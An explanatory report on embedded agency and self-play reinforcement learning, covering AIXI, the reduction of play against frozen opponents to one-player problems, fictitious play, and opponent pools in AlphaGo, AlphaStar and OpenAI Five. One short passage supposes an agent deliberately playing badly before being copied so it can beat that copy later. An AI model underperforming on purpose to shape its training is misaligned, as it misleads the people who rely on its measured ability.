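# Does training against frozen copies of oneself count as embedded agency?

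## What do "embedded agency" and "self-play" mean?

An agent has embedded agency if it is part of the world it acts on and reasons about. Self-play is a way of training computer programs, mostly to play games, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Often these copies are frozen, meaning that the training software saves a version of the program and later uses it as an opponent that no longer learns. The idea of embedded agency comes from theoretical work on what a rational agent is, while self-play comes from engineering practice. The two ideas are related because a program in self-play learns from a world that contains the program itself, or at least something very like it.

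### Alexei and Emmy

Both ideas use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. An *agent* chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, a number. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that interacts with an "external environment", and the word "external" is the source of the difficulty.

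*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he does not exist inside the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom".

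The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing only that some computer program generates its environment. At step *k* it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a candidate program for the environment, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, would output exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* under consideration. Each program has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so shorter programs count for more. The maxima and sums further left represent planning from the present step to the last one, *m*, alternating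 between taking the best action and averaging over what the environment might return.

Actions enter *U* as an input, alongside *q*, and no program in the sum has to account for where they came from. This is a mathematical version of a Cartesian boundary between agent and environment, crossed only by actions in one direction and by observations and rewards in the other. (The name refers to Descartes, who took mind and body to be separate substances.) *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) accordingly calls AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", an agent that assumes nothing in the environment can affect its policy. AIXI also can't be part of any environment it considers, because it is uncomputable and those environments are all computable.

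Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei can compare the results of different inputs to his function, but Emmy has no function to feed, because her choosing an action is itself one more event in her environment. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of agents like her, and they give four marks by which to know them. An embedded agent

- has no well-defined input and output channels;
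- is smaller than its environment, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it;
- can reason about itself and improve itself;
- consists of parts like those of the environment, which can change or work against one another.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four overlap, and their example of an overlap is the one that matters for self-play. An environment much larger than the agent might contain other copies of the agent, which would destroy any well-defined channels. If two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, whatever one decides, the other decides too, and it is no longer obvious which events count as the first robot's output. On Demski and Garrabrant's account, the answer depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself", since you might think you control both robots or only your own.

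### Embedded in situation, embedded in reasoning

In this report, an agent is *embedded in situation* if it is part of the environment it acts on, whether or not it represents this fact. It is *embedded in reasoning* if its predictions and choices take account of its being part of that environment.

The literature uses "embedded" for both embeddedness in reasoning and embeddedness in situation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that agents are part of their environment, yet standard reinforcement learning produces "decoupled" agents, which treat their policies as separate from the world. They propose an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, which is embeddedness in reasoning. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also reserves "embedded agency" for agents that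 model themselves as part of the world. However, Wyeth and Hutter review a variant of AIXI by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This is purely embeddedness in situation, since it holds regardless of what the bits represent.

Three of the four marks describe an agent's situation: whether it has clean channels, how large it is and what it is made of. These facts would hold even if the agent had never considered them, though they affect how it reasons. For example, an agent that cannot store its world must reason with rougher models. The fourth mark, the ability to reason about oneself, clearly concerns reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant put self-improvement under the same heading, but it is harder to classify, because a system can alter itself with or without a model of what it is altering.

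Either sense can apply without the other. A program that approximated AIXI on a physical computer would be embedded in situation, since somebody could unplug it, but its calculations would not account for that possibility. Reflective AIXI, a variant that can reason about environments containing other agents of its own kind, is the reverse case. Wyeth and Hutter think it is an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they also call it computationally unbounded, which fits poorly with the idea that embedded agents are small.

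Every program that runs is part of the physical world. If that were enough to make it an embedded agent, a chess program on a laptop would be one, and self-play would make no difference. The interesting question is whether the program is embedded in a particular environment, in this case the one it trains in, which consists of the game and the opponent.

### The self-play loop

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play by an agent's interaction with "copies or past versions" of itself. The agent here is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the many adjustable numbers inside it. The network in training is the *learner*. A saved copy of its weights that no longer changes is a *snapshot*, and the stored set of snapshots is the *opponent pool*. The procedure that changes the learner's weights after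 games, such as gradient descent, is the *update rule*. With frozen copies, the training goes round like this:

1. The learner, with its current weights, plays a batch of games against a snapshot, and the training program records what the learner observed, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The update rule works out from this record how to change each weight, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.
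3. The training program changes the learner's weights accordingly and leaves the snapshot's weights alone.
4. Now and then, the program saves a copy of the learner's current weights to the opponent pool.
5. The program draws the next opponent from the pool, and play begins again.

Steps 4 and 5 can run at different intervals from the other steps and from each other. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. They added a snapshot to the pool every 2,000 updates and drew new opponents from it every 200 updates. Methods for choosing among the snapshots vary, and many favour recent ones.

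Two methods related to this loop can be set aside for now. In *mirror self-play*, both players use the learner's current weights, so the opponent changes whenever the learner does. In the general framework of Zhang and colleagues, each round trains a newly initialised policy against the stored ones and then adds it to the store. If the new policy starts from scratch, its opponents are its predecessors, but it is hard to call them its former selves. The question about copies of oneself applies most clearly when a single network carries on from one round to the next, as in the five steps above.

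### What "the learner" can mean

So far "the learner" has meant the network in training. That works for describing the loop, but asking whether the learner is in its own environment requires a more precise term, because "the learner" can refer to at least three things.

It can mean *the policy in one game*. During a game, the weights are fixed and the network is a rule for turning observations into actions. Programmers often keep this rule separate from whatever modifies it. For example, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes a software library in which one component selects actions and another updates the first. Two different learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning, can work on the same stored table of values, so the policy is the same kind of object under either method.

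It can mean *the weights over training*, the whole sequence of settings the network passes through, from its first random values to its last. A snapshot is one member of this sequence, kept after training has moved on.

Or it can mean *the weights plus the update rule*. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) takes this line in defining an agent by how it updates itself from interaction as well as by how it selects actions. The update rule is a definite mathematical object. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) it is a mapping from the current weights θ, the rule's own auxiliary quantities ξ and the collected data *D* to a change in the weights:

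$$f(\theta_t,\xi_t,\mathcal{D}_t) := \Delta\theta_t$$

Suppose a learner has been through 50,000 updates and is playing a snapshot saved at 30,000. If the learner is its current policy, the opponent is a different and perhaps much weaker policy, so "copy of itself" is only loosely accurate. If the learner is the weights over the course of training, the opponent is an earlier stage of the learner, and the environment does contain a part of it. If the learner is the weights plus the update rule, the snapshot copies only the weights. No rule updates them, so the snapshot doesn't learn from the game.

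The choice of what to count as the agent matters even without an opponent. In the AIXI model, the environment cannot change the agent's policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning it can, because the update rule rewrites the policy's weights in response to rewards. If the agent is only the policy, the environment is altering it from outside. If the agent also includes the update rule, it adapts to observations and rewards as AIXI does, and the boundary between agent and environment is unchanged.

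Time scale matters in a similar way. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies an agent among peers that keep their policies fixed during each episode of play and update them between episodes. Within an episode, the peers can be treated entirely as part of the environment. Across episodes, their updates change the agent's environment, which Malenfant describes as moving the boundary between agent and world. These peers are separate learners, not frozen copies of the agent, so the case is only similar, but it suggests that the answer may differ between a single game and the whole of training.

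### The two views and what hangs on them

One view is that the learner in self-play is an embedded agent, because the opponents that make up much of its environment are copies of it, and its learning determines what later copies will be. On this view, no boundary like Alexei's screen and controller separates the learner from its environment, since both contain the learner's weights, old or new.

The opposing view is that a frozen copy is part of the game, since its way of responding is fixed. The learner faces it as Alexei faces his video game, and would have exactly the same problem to solve if an identical opponent had come from somewhere else.

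There appears to be no published debate on exactly this question, so the premises for the two views have to come from works on other topics. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) provides one for the first view, noting that an agent in self-play helps shape the environment it learns from. Rho and colleagues provide one for the second by showing that a two-player game against a fixed opponent reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem.

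The closest thing to a discussion of the two ideas together is a pair of neighbouring paragraphs in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015). They define a dualistic model as one that keeps agent and environment distinct: the agent affects its environment only through its actions, and nothing else about the agent is available to the environment. They call this model accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. They then say that the difference between dualistic and embedded agents becomes relevant when similar agents meet, especially when the agents run the same source code. Both remarks apply to a Go program that plays against its own snapshots, a case they do not discuss.

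The answer affects how we should interpret the success of self-play. Zhang and colleagues credit the method with strategies that surpass human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. If training against frozen copies is a case of embedded agency, these results are some evidence that trained systems can cope with being embedded, even though Demski and Garrabrant find no adequate theory of how an agent should do so. If it is not, the results show that such systems are very good at Alexei's kind of problem but leave Emmy's unsolved.

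The evidence would be limited even on the first reading. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the most impressive results of training with several agents come from purely competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or from purely cooperative tasks. Situations that mix the two remain unsolved. Two players in a purely competitive game gain nothing by cooperating, so we can learn very little from a program's record at Go about how it would treat a copy of itself that it could bargain with.

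## What problem does a learner face when its opponent is a frozen copy?

A learner whose opponent is frozen faces an ordinary one-player problem, because the opponent's moves act as chance events in the environment, with probabilities that depend on the position. This equivalence is exact, but it holds only while the opponent, or the mix of opponents, stays the same.

### From two players to one

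Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching the next state *s′* depends only on the present state *s* and the agent's action *a*. A two-player game does not fit this pattern, because the transition probability P(s′|s,a,b) and the learner's reward r(s,a,b) also depend on the other player's move *b*.

Now let the opponent be a snapshot. Its weights do not change, so in any given state it plays each move *b* with a fixed probability, μ(b|s). Weighting each move by that probability and adding up gives

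$$P'(s'|s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b),\qquad r'(s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b|s)\,r(s,a,b)$$

The opponent's move no longer appears on the left-hand side of either equation, so P′ and r′ define a single-player Markov decision process. Any policy the learner uses has the same expected total reward in this process as in the original game, so the best policies are the same in both.

Suppose a robot is learning sumo against a frozen snapshot of itself that braces 70% of the time and backs away 30% of the time. A charge throws a bracing opponent out of the ring with probability 0.1 and a retreating one with probability 0.6. The learner's chance of winning with a charge is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. It could learn this probability by charging many times, without representing its opponent as a player with options.

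Rho and colleagues derive the same equations with an integral in place of the sum, since their robots choose from a continuous range of movements. The result also holds with more than two players. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) point out in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* that if all the other players' strategies stay fixed, the learner faces a standard single-agent problem whose transition function combines the environment's dynamics with the other players' policies.

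*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the five-against-five computer game Dota 2. Its network has a memory whose contents change throughout a game, so a copy with frozen weights can still respond differently to the same scene depending on what came before. The reduction still holds if *s* includes the contents of the opponent's memory, but the learner cannot see those contents, so it has to act on partial knowledge of the state.

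### One round of rock-paper-scissors

A single round of rock-paper-scissors has no next state, only a reward: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Suppose the snapshot plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. The learner's expected reward for each move is a sum of three terms, one for each move the snapshot can play.

| Learner's move | Against rock (0.5) | Against paper (0.3) | Against scissors (0.2) | Expected reward |
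|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

The best policy is to play paper every time, for an average of 0.3 per round. Any mixture of moves earns less. If the snapshot is a fresh copy, the learner starts with the same mix of moves as its opponent and earns 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, as symmetry requires. Training then shifts it towards paper.

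These sums depend only on the opponent's three probabilities. The learner gets the same rewards, and so has the same thing to learn, whether those probabilities belong to its past self, a stranger's program or a weighted spinner.

### When the opponent comes from a pool

Suppose the learner settles on playing paper every time, and the training program saves it. The pool now holds two snapshots, the old mixed player and the new all-paper player. Before each match, the program picks one of them at random with equal probability. In a one-round match, the learner can average its expected payoffs against the two. Rock is worth −0.55, paper +0.15 and scissors +0.40, so scissors is now the best move.

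In a longer match, averaging is no longer enough. The program draws the opponent's identity, *k*, with some probability ρ(k) before play begins and then leaves it alone. As Qin and colleagues put it, the pool amounts to a mixed strategy, which chooses a policy before the game and commits to it until the end. The full state of the one-player problem is therefore the pair (*s*, *k*). The learner sees *s* but has to infer *k* from how the opponent behaves, and after watching it play moves b₁ to bₜ in states s₁ to sₜ the correct odds are

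$$\Pr(k\,|\,\text{moves so far})\;\propto\;\rho(k)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu_k(b_i|s_i)$$

A learner can gain by working out which frozen opponent it is playing, even over two rounds. If the opponent opens with rock or scissors, it must be the old mixed player, and the learner should answer with paper. If it opens with paper, the probability that it is the all-paper player rises from 50% to about 77%, and the learner should play scissors. A learner that remembers the first round can expect 0.975 over the two rounds, while one that forgets can expect at most 0.8, by playing scissors twice. The learner still faces a one-player problem, with the opponent's identity as a hidden variable.

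DeepMind's researchers used a pool of frozen players to test changes to AlphaStar, their system for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned in a changing population of agents, which made it hard to tell whether a given change to the learning algorithm had helped. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore compared versions of the algorithm by training each one against an even mixture of ten frozen players, to avoid "multi-agent dynamics". In one comparison, they let the part of the network that predicts the winner use the opponent's observations, but only during training. The average win rate against the frozen players was 82% with this information and 22% without it.

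### How real systems choose opponents

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the human European champion, played only frozen opponents in its self-play stage. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained to predict expert moves, then trained it further for 10,000 iterations of 128 games each. In each iteration, the current network played an earlier version drawn at random from a pool, and every 500 iterations its current weights joined the pool. Playing earlier versions was meant to keep the network from overfitting to its current self. The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from.

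AlphaGo's successors trained against more recent versions of themselves. In AlphaGo Zero, the best player from all previous iterations generated the games. AlphaZero dropped this selection step. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it kept a single network, updated it continually and always generated games with the latest weights. This is mirror self-play, which uses no frozen copies.

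OpenAI Five, which trained from June 2018 to April 2019, mixed the two. It played 80% of its games against its latest weights and 20% against past versions, which Berner and colleagues included so that the system would not forget how to handle a wide range of strategies. The choice among past versions was not uniform. Each had a quality score *q*, and its chance of selection was proportional to e to the power *q*. Every ten iterations the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the learner beat past version *i*, that version's score fell by

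$$\frac{\eta}{N\,p_i}$$

where *N* is the number of past versions, *pᵢ* is the chance of drawing version *i*, and η is 0.01. A loss for the learner left the score unchanged. Dividing by *pᵢ* makes up for the fact that some versions come up less often than others, so that on average a version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the learner beats it.

StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in a circle, so a learner that only plays its current self can cycle through them without improving. AlphaStar therefore needed a more elaborate arrangement, which DeepMind (2019) called the League and described as extending self-play from one agent to a group. The League trained twelve agents at once for 44 days. Three were *main agents*, one for each of the game's races. The other nine were *exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the League as a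 whole. The League regularly added frozen copies of all twelve, and by the end it had almost 900 players.

Each of AlphaStar's main agents spent 35% of its games on self-play against the latest main agents and 50% on frozen players from the whole League. The other 15% went to past main agents that it could no longer beat and to past exploiters, or to more self-play if there were none. So its opponents were both current and frozen, and many were never copies of the learner. Whether a frozen opponent is a copy makes no difference to the reduction, since a frozen exploiter contributes its move probabilities to P′ just as a frozen former self does.

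To choose among frozen players, Vinyals and colleagues introduced *prioritised* sampling. Drawing uniformly from the past wastes games, because a strong learner beats most old players almost every time. Instead, learner *A* meets frozen player *B* with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate players and *f* is a weighting function. The default, f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest and gives no weight at all to one it always beats. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the learner's own level. Vinyals and colleagues used it for the exploiters that target main agents and for main agents that were struggling.

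Suppose a learner beats three frozen players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, it meets the easiest in about 1% of games, the middle one in 28% and the hardest in 71%. The alternative weighting gives 18%, 50% and 32%.

In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) combined the same elements in different proportions to train agents for a simple fighting game. Their prioritised method played 80% of games in mirror self-play and the rest against a store of at most 16 snapshots, weighted by (1 − x) to the power ½. This spreads games much more evenly than squaring (1 − x) does, and would give 16%, 37% and 47% in the example above. Agents trained this way had a positive average return against agents trained by each of the three other methods, but they were not significantly harder to exploit than agents trained by mirror self-play alone.

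McDonald and colleagues measured exploitability by freezing each finished agent and training new learners to beat it. Each new learner faces the same one-player problem, except that it is not descended from the frozen agent.

Rho and colleagues trained their learner only against past snapshots, reasoning that an opponent that changes with every update is a moving target. The learner played the most recent snapshot with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise an older one chosen uniformly at random. Storing a separate opponent for each of 4,096 simultaneous games would have used too much memory, so they split the games into ten groups that each shared one. After 70,000 updates, the final policy won or drew more than half its games against every snapshot tested.

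Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also used only frozen opponents, but theirs were not copies of the learner. A team of simulated drones with nets chased a single drone, and each side trained in its own loop against snapshots of the other. Half the episodes used the other side's latest policy, and half used a prioritised draw from its past policies, with squared weights. Gavin and Bronz remark that freezing the opponents reduces each episode to a cooperative problem. The pursuers still have to work with one another, so it is not quite a one-player problem. OpenAI Five had the same complication, since copies of a single network controlled all five of a team's heroes. Summing over *b* removes the opponents but leaves the teammates, unless one counts the whole team as the learner.

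### Why the reduction lasts only until the next refresh

P′ contains the opponent's policy, so a new opponent means a new P′. Rho and colleagues say that self-play repeatedly changes the learner's decision problem, and they call their own distribution of opponents "piecewise stationary" because it stays constant for a while between changes. In the rock-paper-scissors example, adding one snapshot to the pool changed the best move from paper to scissors. The old snapshot was the same as before, but paper, the correct solution to the old problem, became a mediocre answer to the new one.

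How long each problem lasts varies a good deal between systems.

| System | Opponents | What changes the mix |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Frozen | A new copy every 500 iterations |
| AlphaZero | Current | Every update of the network |
| OpenAI Five | Both | Every update; a new copy every 10 iterations; scores change after wins over past versions |
| AlphaStar's main agents | Both | Every update; new copies at intervals; win rates under constant re-estimation |
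| Rho and colleagues | Frozen | A new draw every 200 updates, a new copy every 2,000 |
| McDonald and colleagues | Both | Every update; a new copy and new win rates every 614,400 steps |
| Gavin and Bronz | Frozen, from the other side | A new copy when a side's performance against the whole opposing pool passes a threshold |

With prioritised sampling, the problem can change even when no copy joins the pool. Suppose the learner that beats three frozen players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time improves against the hardest one until it wins half of those games. Under the squared weighting, that player's share of the learner's games drops from 71% to 49%. All three opponents play as they did before, but the learner's progress has changed how often it meets each of them. The reduction still holds for any single game, because the opponent is drawn before the first move. Over a longer stretch of training,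 it holds only while the win-rate estimates stay fixed, as they do between snapshots in McDonald and colleagues' system.

Games against current weights are the limiting case, since every update changes the opponent. In OpenAI Five, the opponent changed even during a game. At first, Berner and colleagues used one set of weights for a whole game of Dota 2, so the data from the opening were an hour or more out of date by the time the learner trained on them. They switched to sending the learner about 30 seconds of play at a time, updating the weights and then continuing the same game. Each round trip took one to two minutes, so a 45-minute game run at half speed spanned dozens of these cycles.

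In the 80% of games that OpenAI Five played against its latest weights, the opponent's policy changed during play, so no single P′ described the whole game. In the other 20%, only the learner's weights changed. That does not affect the reduction, because P′ is built from the rules of the game and the opponent's policy, neither of which includes the learner's weights.

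## What are the reasons for saying that self-play puts the learner inside its environment?

The case for calling the learner embedded rests on where its opponent came from, which the reduction to a one-player problem leaves out. The opponent is a frozen copy of the learner, shaped by the learner's own training. It entered the environment because a program copied the learner's weights, regardless of the learner's moves. Each of these three facts gives a separate argument, and the arguments hold for different meanings of "the learner".

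### A copy of the agent in the environment

Copies cause trouble for an embedded agent because, to pick the best action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. Alexei can do this because his game responds only to the buttons he presses, but neither of the two identical robots can imagine acting differently while holding the other's behaviour fixed.

Demski and Garrabrant treat this as part of a more general difficulty with asking "what if I did otherwise?" Their simplest example involves only one agent, which must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain it will take the ten, it assigns zero probability to taking the five, and the usual formula for what would follow from taking the five divides zero by zero.

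A freshly saved snapshot looks like the second robot. It has the same weights as the learner, so both players choose each move with the same probabilities in the same position.

The resemblance weakens once the learner starts to learn. Suppose it shifts towards paper, as in the earlier round of rock-paper-scissors. It gains because the snapshot still plays rock half the time, whereas it would gain nothing if the snapshot shifted in step with it. The learner also doesn't have to imagine its alternatives, because it tries all three moves many times and learns from the rewards what each is worth against a fixed opponent. The division by zero doesn't arise as long as the learner keeps trying every move.

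The learner and the snapshot are linked only through their shared past. The snapshot behaves somewhat like the learner because it is a copy of an earlier version, but nothing the learner does now can change it.

One version of the copy argument survives this reply. Suppose a policy always plays rock and the program has just saved it. If we think of a policy as a function from observations to moves, one function determines what both players do, and if that function gave paper instead, both would play paper. This is a real case of the two-robot problem, and it applies to the policy in one game, provided that both players see the same thing and no update has come between them. But the second condition holds only briefly, and AlphaGo drew its opponents from its whole pool, so most of them were many updates out of date. The training loop also makes no use of the possibility that both players might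 change together, since each update changes the learner slightly and leaves the snapshot as it was.

If the learner is the weights over the course of training, the environment does contain an earlier stage of it. But that stage has no control over the learner's present choices, so it doesn't make the learner's channels less clearly defined, as the second robot would. If the learner is the weights plus the update rule, the argument fails because the snapshot copies only the weights.

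The snapshot's size gives a weaker reason for calling the learner embedded. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million weights, according to Berner and colleagues, so a single opponent was about as complicated as the learner and a pool of them was far more complicated. No learner could store an accurate, detailed model of such an environment, and being too small to model one's world is one of the four marks of embedded agency. But an unrelated network of the same size would make the environment just as large, so this reason isn't specific to self-play.

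### Opponents that the learner made

The learner in rock-paper-scissors had settled on playing paper every time. If the program keeps only the latest snapshot, the next generation faces an all-paper opponent and learns to play scissors. The generation after that learns rock, and the one after that learns paper, which puts the learner back where it was three generations earlier. Every generation beats its predecessor in every round, but the series makes no progress. *InnateCoder* (2025) calls this procedure, in which each new policy learns to beat only the latest one, *iterated best response*.

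The rules of the game don't change during this cycle, and nobody interferes with the training. If the learner stopped updating once it reached paper, every later snapshot would also play paper and the environment would stop changing. The cycle therefore comes from the learner's own updating, although it also needs a game whose moves beat one another in a circle. In a game where the higher of two numbers wins, the same procedure would reach the highest number and stay there.

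The standard remedy is to respond to the average of all past opponents. George Brown introduced this method, called *fictitious play*, in 1951. In each round, both players choose the best reply to the mixture of moves the other has played so far. Brown's version differed slightly from the modern one in the order in which the players update their beliefs, as Berger explains in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time.

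Fictitious play has two players, but one is enough in a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors if both would break ties in the same way. Wang (2025) points out in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that the two players' records are then always identical, so each plays the best reply to the average of its own past moves. The same happens when a learner plays one-round games against a pool of its own snapshots, if the program draws from the pool uniformly and each generation finds the exact best reply.

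Wang also works out the sequence of moves for rock-paper-scissors. The version below starts from paper, to match the example, and breaks ties in the order paper, scissors, rock.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the latest snapshot | paper | scissors | rock | paper | scissors | rock | paper | scissors | rock | paper |
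| Reply to the average of all snapshots | paper | scissors | scissors | scissors | rock | rock | rock | rock | rock | paper |

With averaging, the learner plays paper once, scissors three times, rock five times, paper seven times, and so on in longer and longer runs. After nine generations the pool holds one paper player, three scissors players and five rock players, and the best reply to a random draw from it earns 0.22 per round. After 900 generations it holds 280 paper players, 300 scissors players and 320 rock players, and the best reply earns 0.022.

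Under fictitious play, the pool as a whole becomes hard to exploit if someone draws a player from it at random, but each new generation still plays a single move every time and would lose every round to the right reply. The cycle also continues, though ever more slowly, because each new snapshot makes up a smaller share of the pool. The second snapshot is half of the pool and the 900th is one nine-hundredth of it, so the learner keeps changing its environment, but by less each time.

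These changes may take a very long time to become small. In rock-paper-scissors, making the possible gain ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many generations. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in every such game. Wang refuted the conjecture with a game of ten moves per player, and *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then showed that there is no general limit to how slow it can be. In one of the paper's games, with 20 moves per player, the same reduction takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

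Practical systems only approximate fictitious play. They don't find exact best replies, though *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a weakened version in which each new strategy only has to be an increasingly better reply to the average. Most of them also don't weight the past evenly. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) puts the choice of weights into a single equation for a learner that trains against its own history:

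$$\frac{d}{dt}x(t)\;\propto\;\int_{0}^{t}\kappa(t,s)\,v(x(t),x(s))\,ds$$

Here *x*(*t*) is the learner at time *t*, and *v*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*s*)) is the direction in which it should change to do better against the version of itself from time *s*. The function κ sets how much each past version counts. All versions count equally if κ is 1/*t*, as in fictitious play, and recent ones count for more if κ falls with a version's age.

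If training favors recent snapshots, the learner's influence on its environment doesn't fade. Suppose the latest snapshot always plays 70% of the games, a figure within the range Rho and colleagues used for their robots, and older snapshots share the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always found the exact best reply would keep cycling through the three moves, because the latest snapshot would outweigh all the others combined. The robots showed no sign of such cycling when tested against their old snapshots. Real games are less purely cyclic than rock-paper-scissors, and gradient descent changes a policy gradually instead of jumping to the best reply.

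Berner and colleagues call the danger "strategy collapse". An agent that has to beat only its immediate past version needs only a narrow set of strategies, and it forgets how to deal with the rest. OpenAI Five played some games against older versions to prevent this, and the mixture of versions depended on how fast the learner was improving. When it improved quickly, old opponents soon became unlikely to be selected. When it slowed down, it met a much wider variety of them.

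Forgetting can also happen without a circular game. Qin and colleagues attribute it to gradient descent, which adjusts all of a neural network's weights to beat the current opponent and can overwrite what the network learned about earlier ones. Keeping old opponents in the pool helps with both this problem and cycling. When a learner starts losing to opponents it used to beat, we can't tell from that alone whether cycling or overwriting is the cause.

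Another experiment removes the outside world to isolate the effect of a learner's own updating. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy whose only observation was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A second component learned to predict the policy's future actions. The policy scored well if a frozen copy of this predictor made large errors while the copy that kept learning made small ones. If the predictor stopped learning, both copies would make the same errors and the score would be zero. Policies built from deep linear networks kept up a high score, but those built from ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues compare the procedure to self-play and emphasize that the agent's own learning keeps changing its task.

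One objection is that dualistic agents change their futures too. Alexei's button presses determine which screens he sees later, but nobody thinks this puts him inside the game. We could likewise describe self-play as one long decision problem in which the state is the current pool and each action adds a policy to it. The learner would then be outside this larger game, and its influence on later opponents would be an ordinary consequence of its actions.

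Self-play can be described this way, but the learner does not solve the problem described. An agent that planned across generations might sumo wrestle clumsily on purpose before a copy of it was saved, so that it could easily beat that copy later. Nothing in the five-step loop encourages this, because the update rule counts only the rewards from games already played. The learner affects its later environment but does not take this into account, so it is at most embedded in situation.

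*Reinforcement Learning* explains that fictitious play is called fictitious because each player acts as if the others were playing a fixed strategy, when in fact they are adapting. With frozen snapshots, that assumption is true while the pool stays the same but false over training as a whole. The argument that the learner makes its own opponents therefore applies if the learner is the weights over training, or the weights plus the update rule, because that learner faces the current opponent and helps produce the next one. It does not apply if the learner is the policy in one game, because that policy never learns and its opponent already exists when the game starts.

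### Weights that reach the environment by another route

Under Everitt, Leike and Hutter's definition of a dualistic model, only the agent's actions reach the environment. Saving a snapshot seems to violate this, because the program copies the learner's whole network into the environment.

A snapshot contains far more information about the learner than the learner's moves do. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions for each hero at each of about 20,000 steps in a game. Those choices show what the network did in the situations that came up, while the 159 million weights in a snapshot determine what it would do in any situation.

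Two learners could have made identical moves in every game so far, yet have weights that differ in ways that matter only in positions neither has met. If only their moves affected the environment, their environments would be identical. But once the program saves their weights as frozen opponents, the two learners face different opponents, which will play differently when a game reaches one of those positions. So a learner's actions alone do not determine what its environment becomes.

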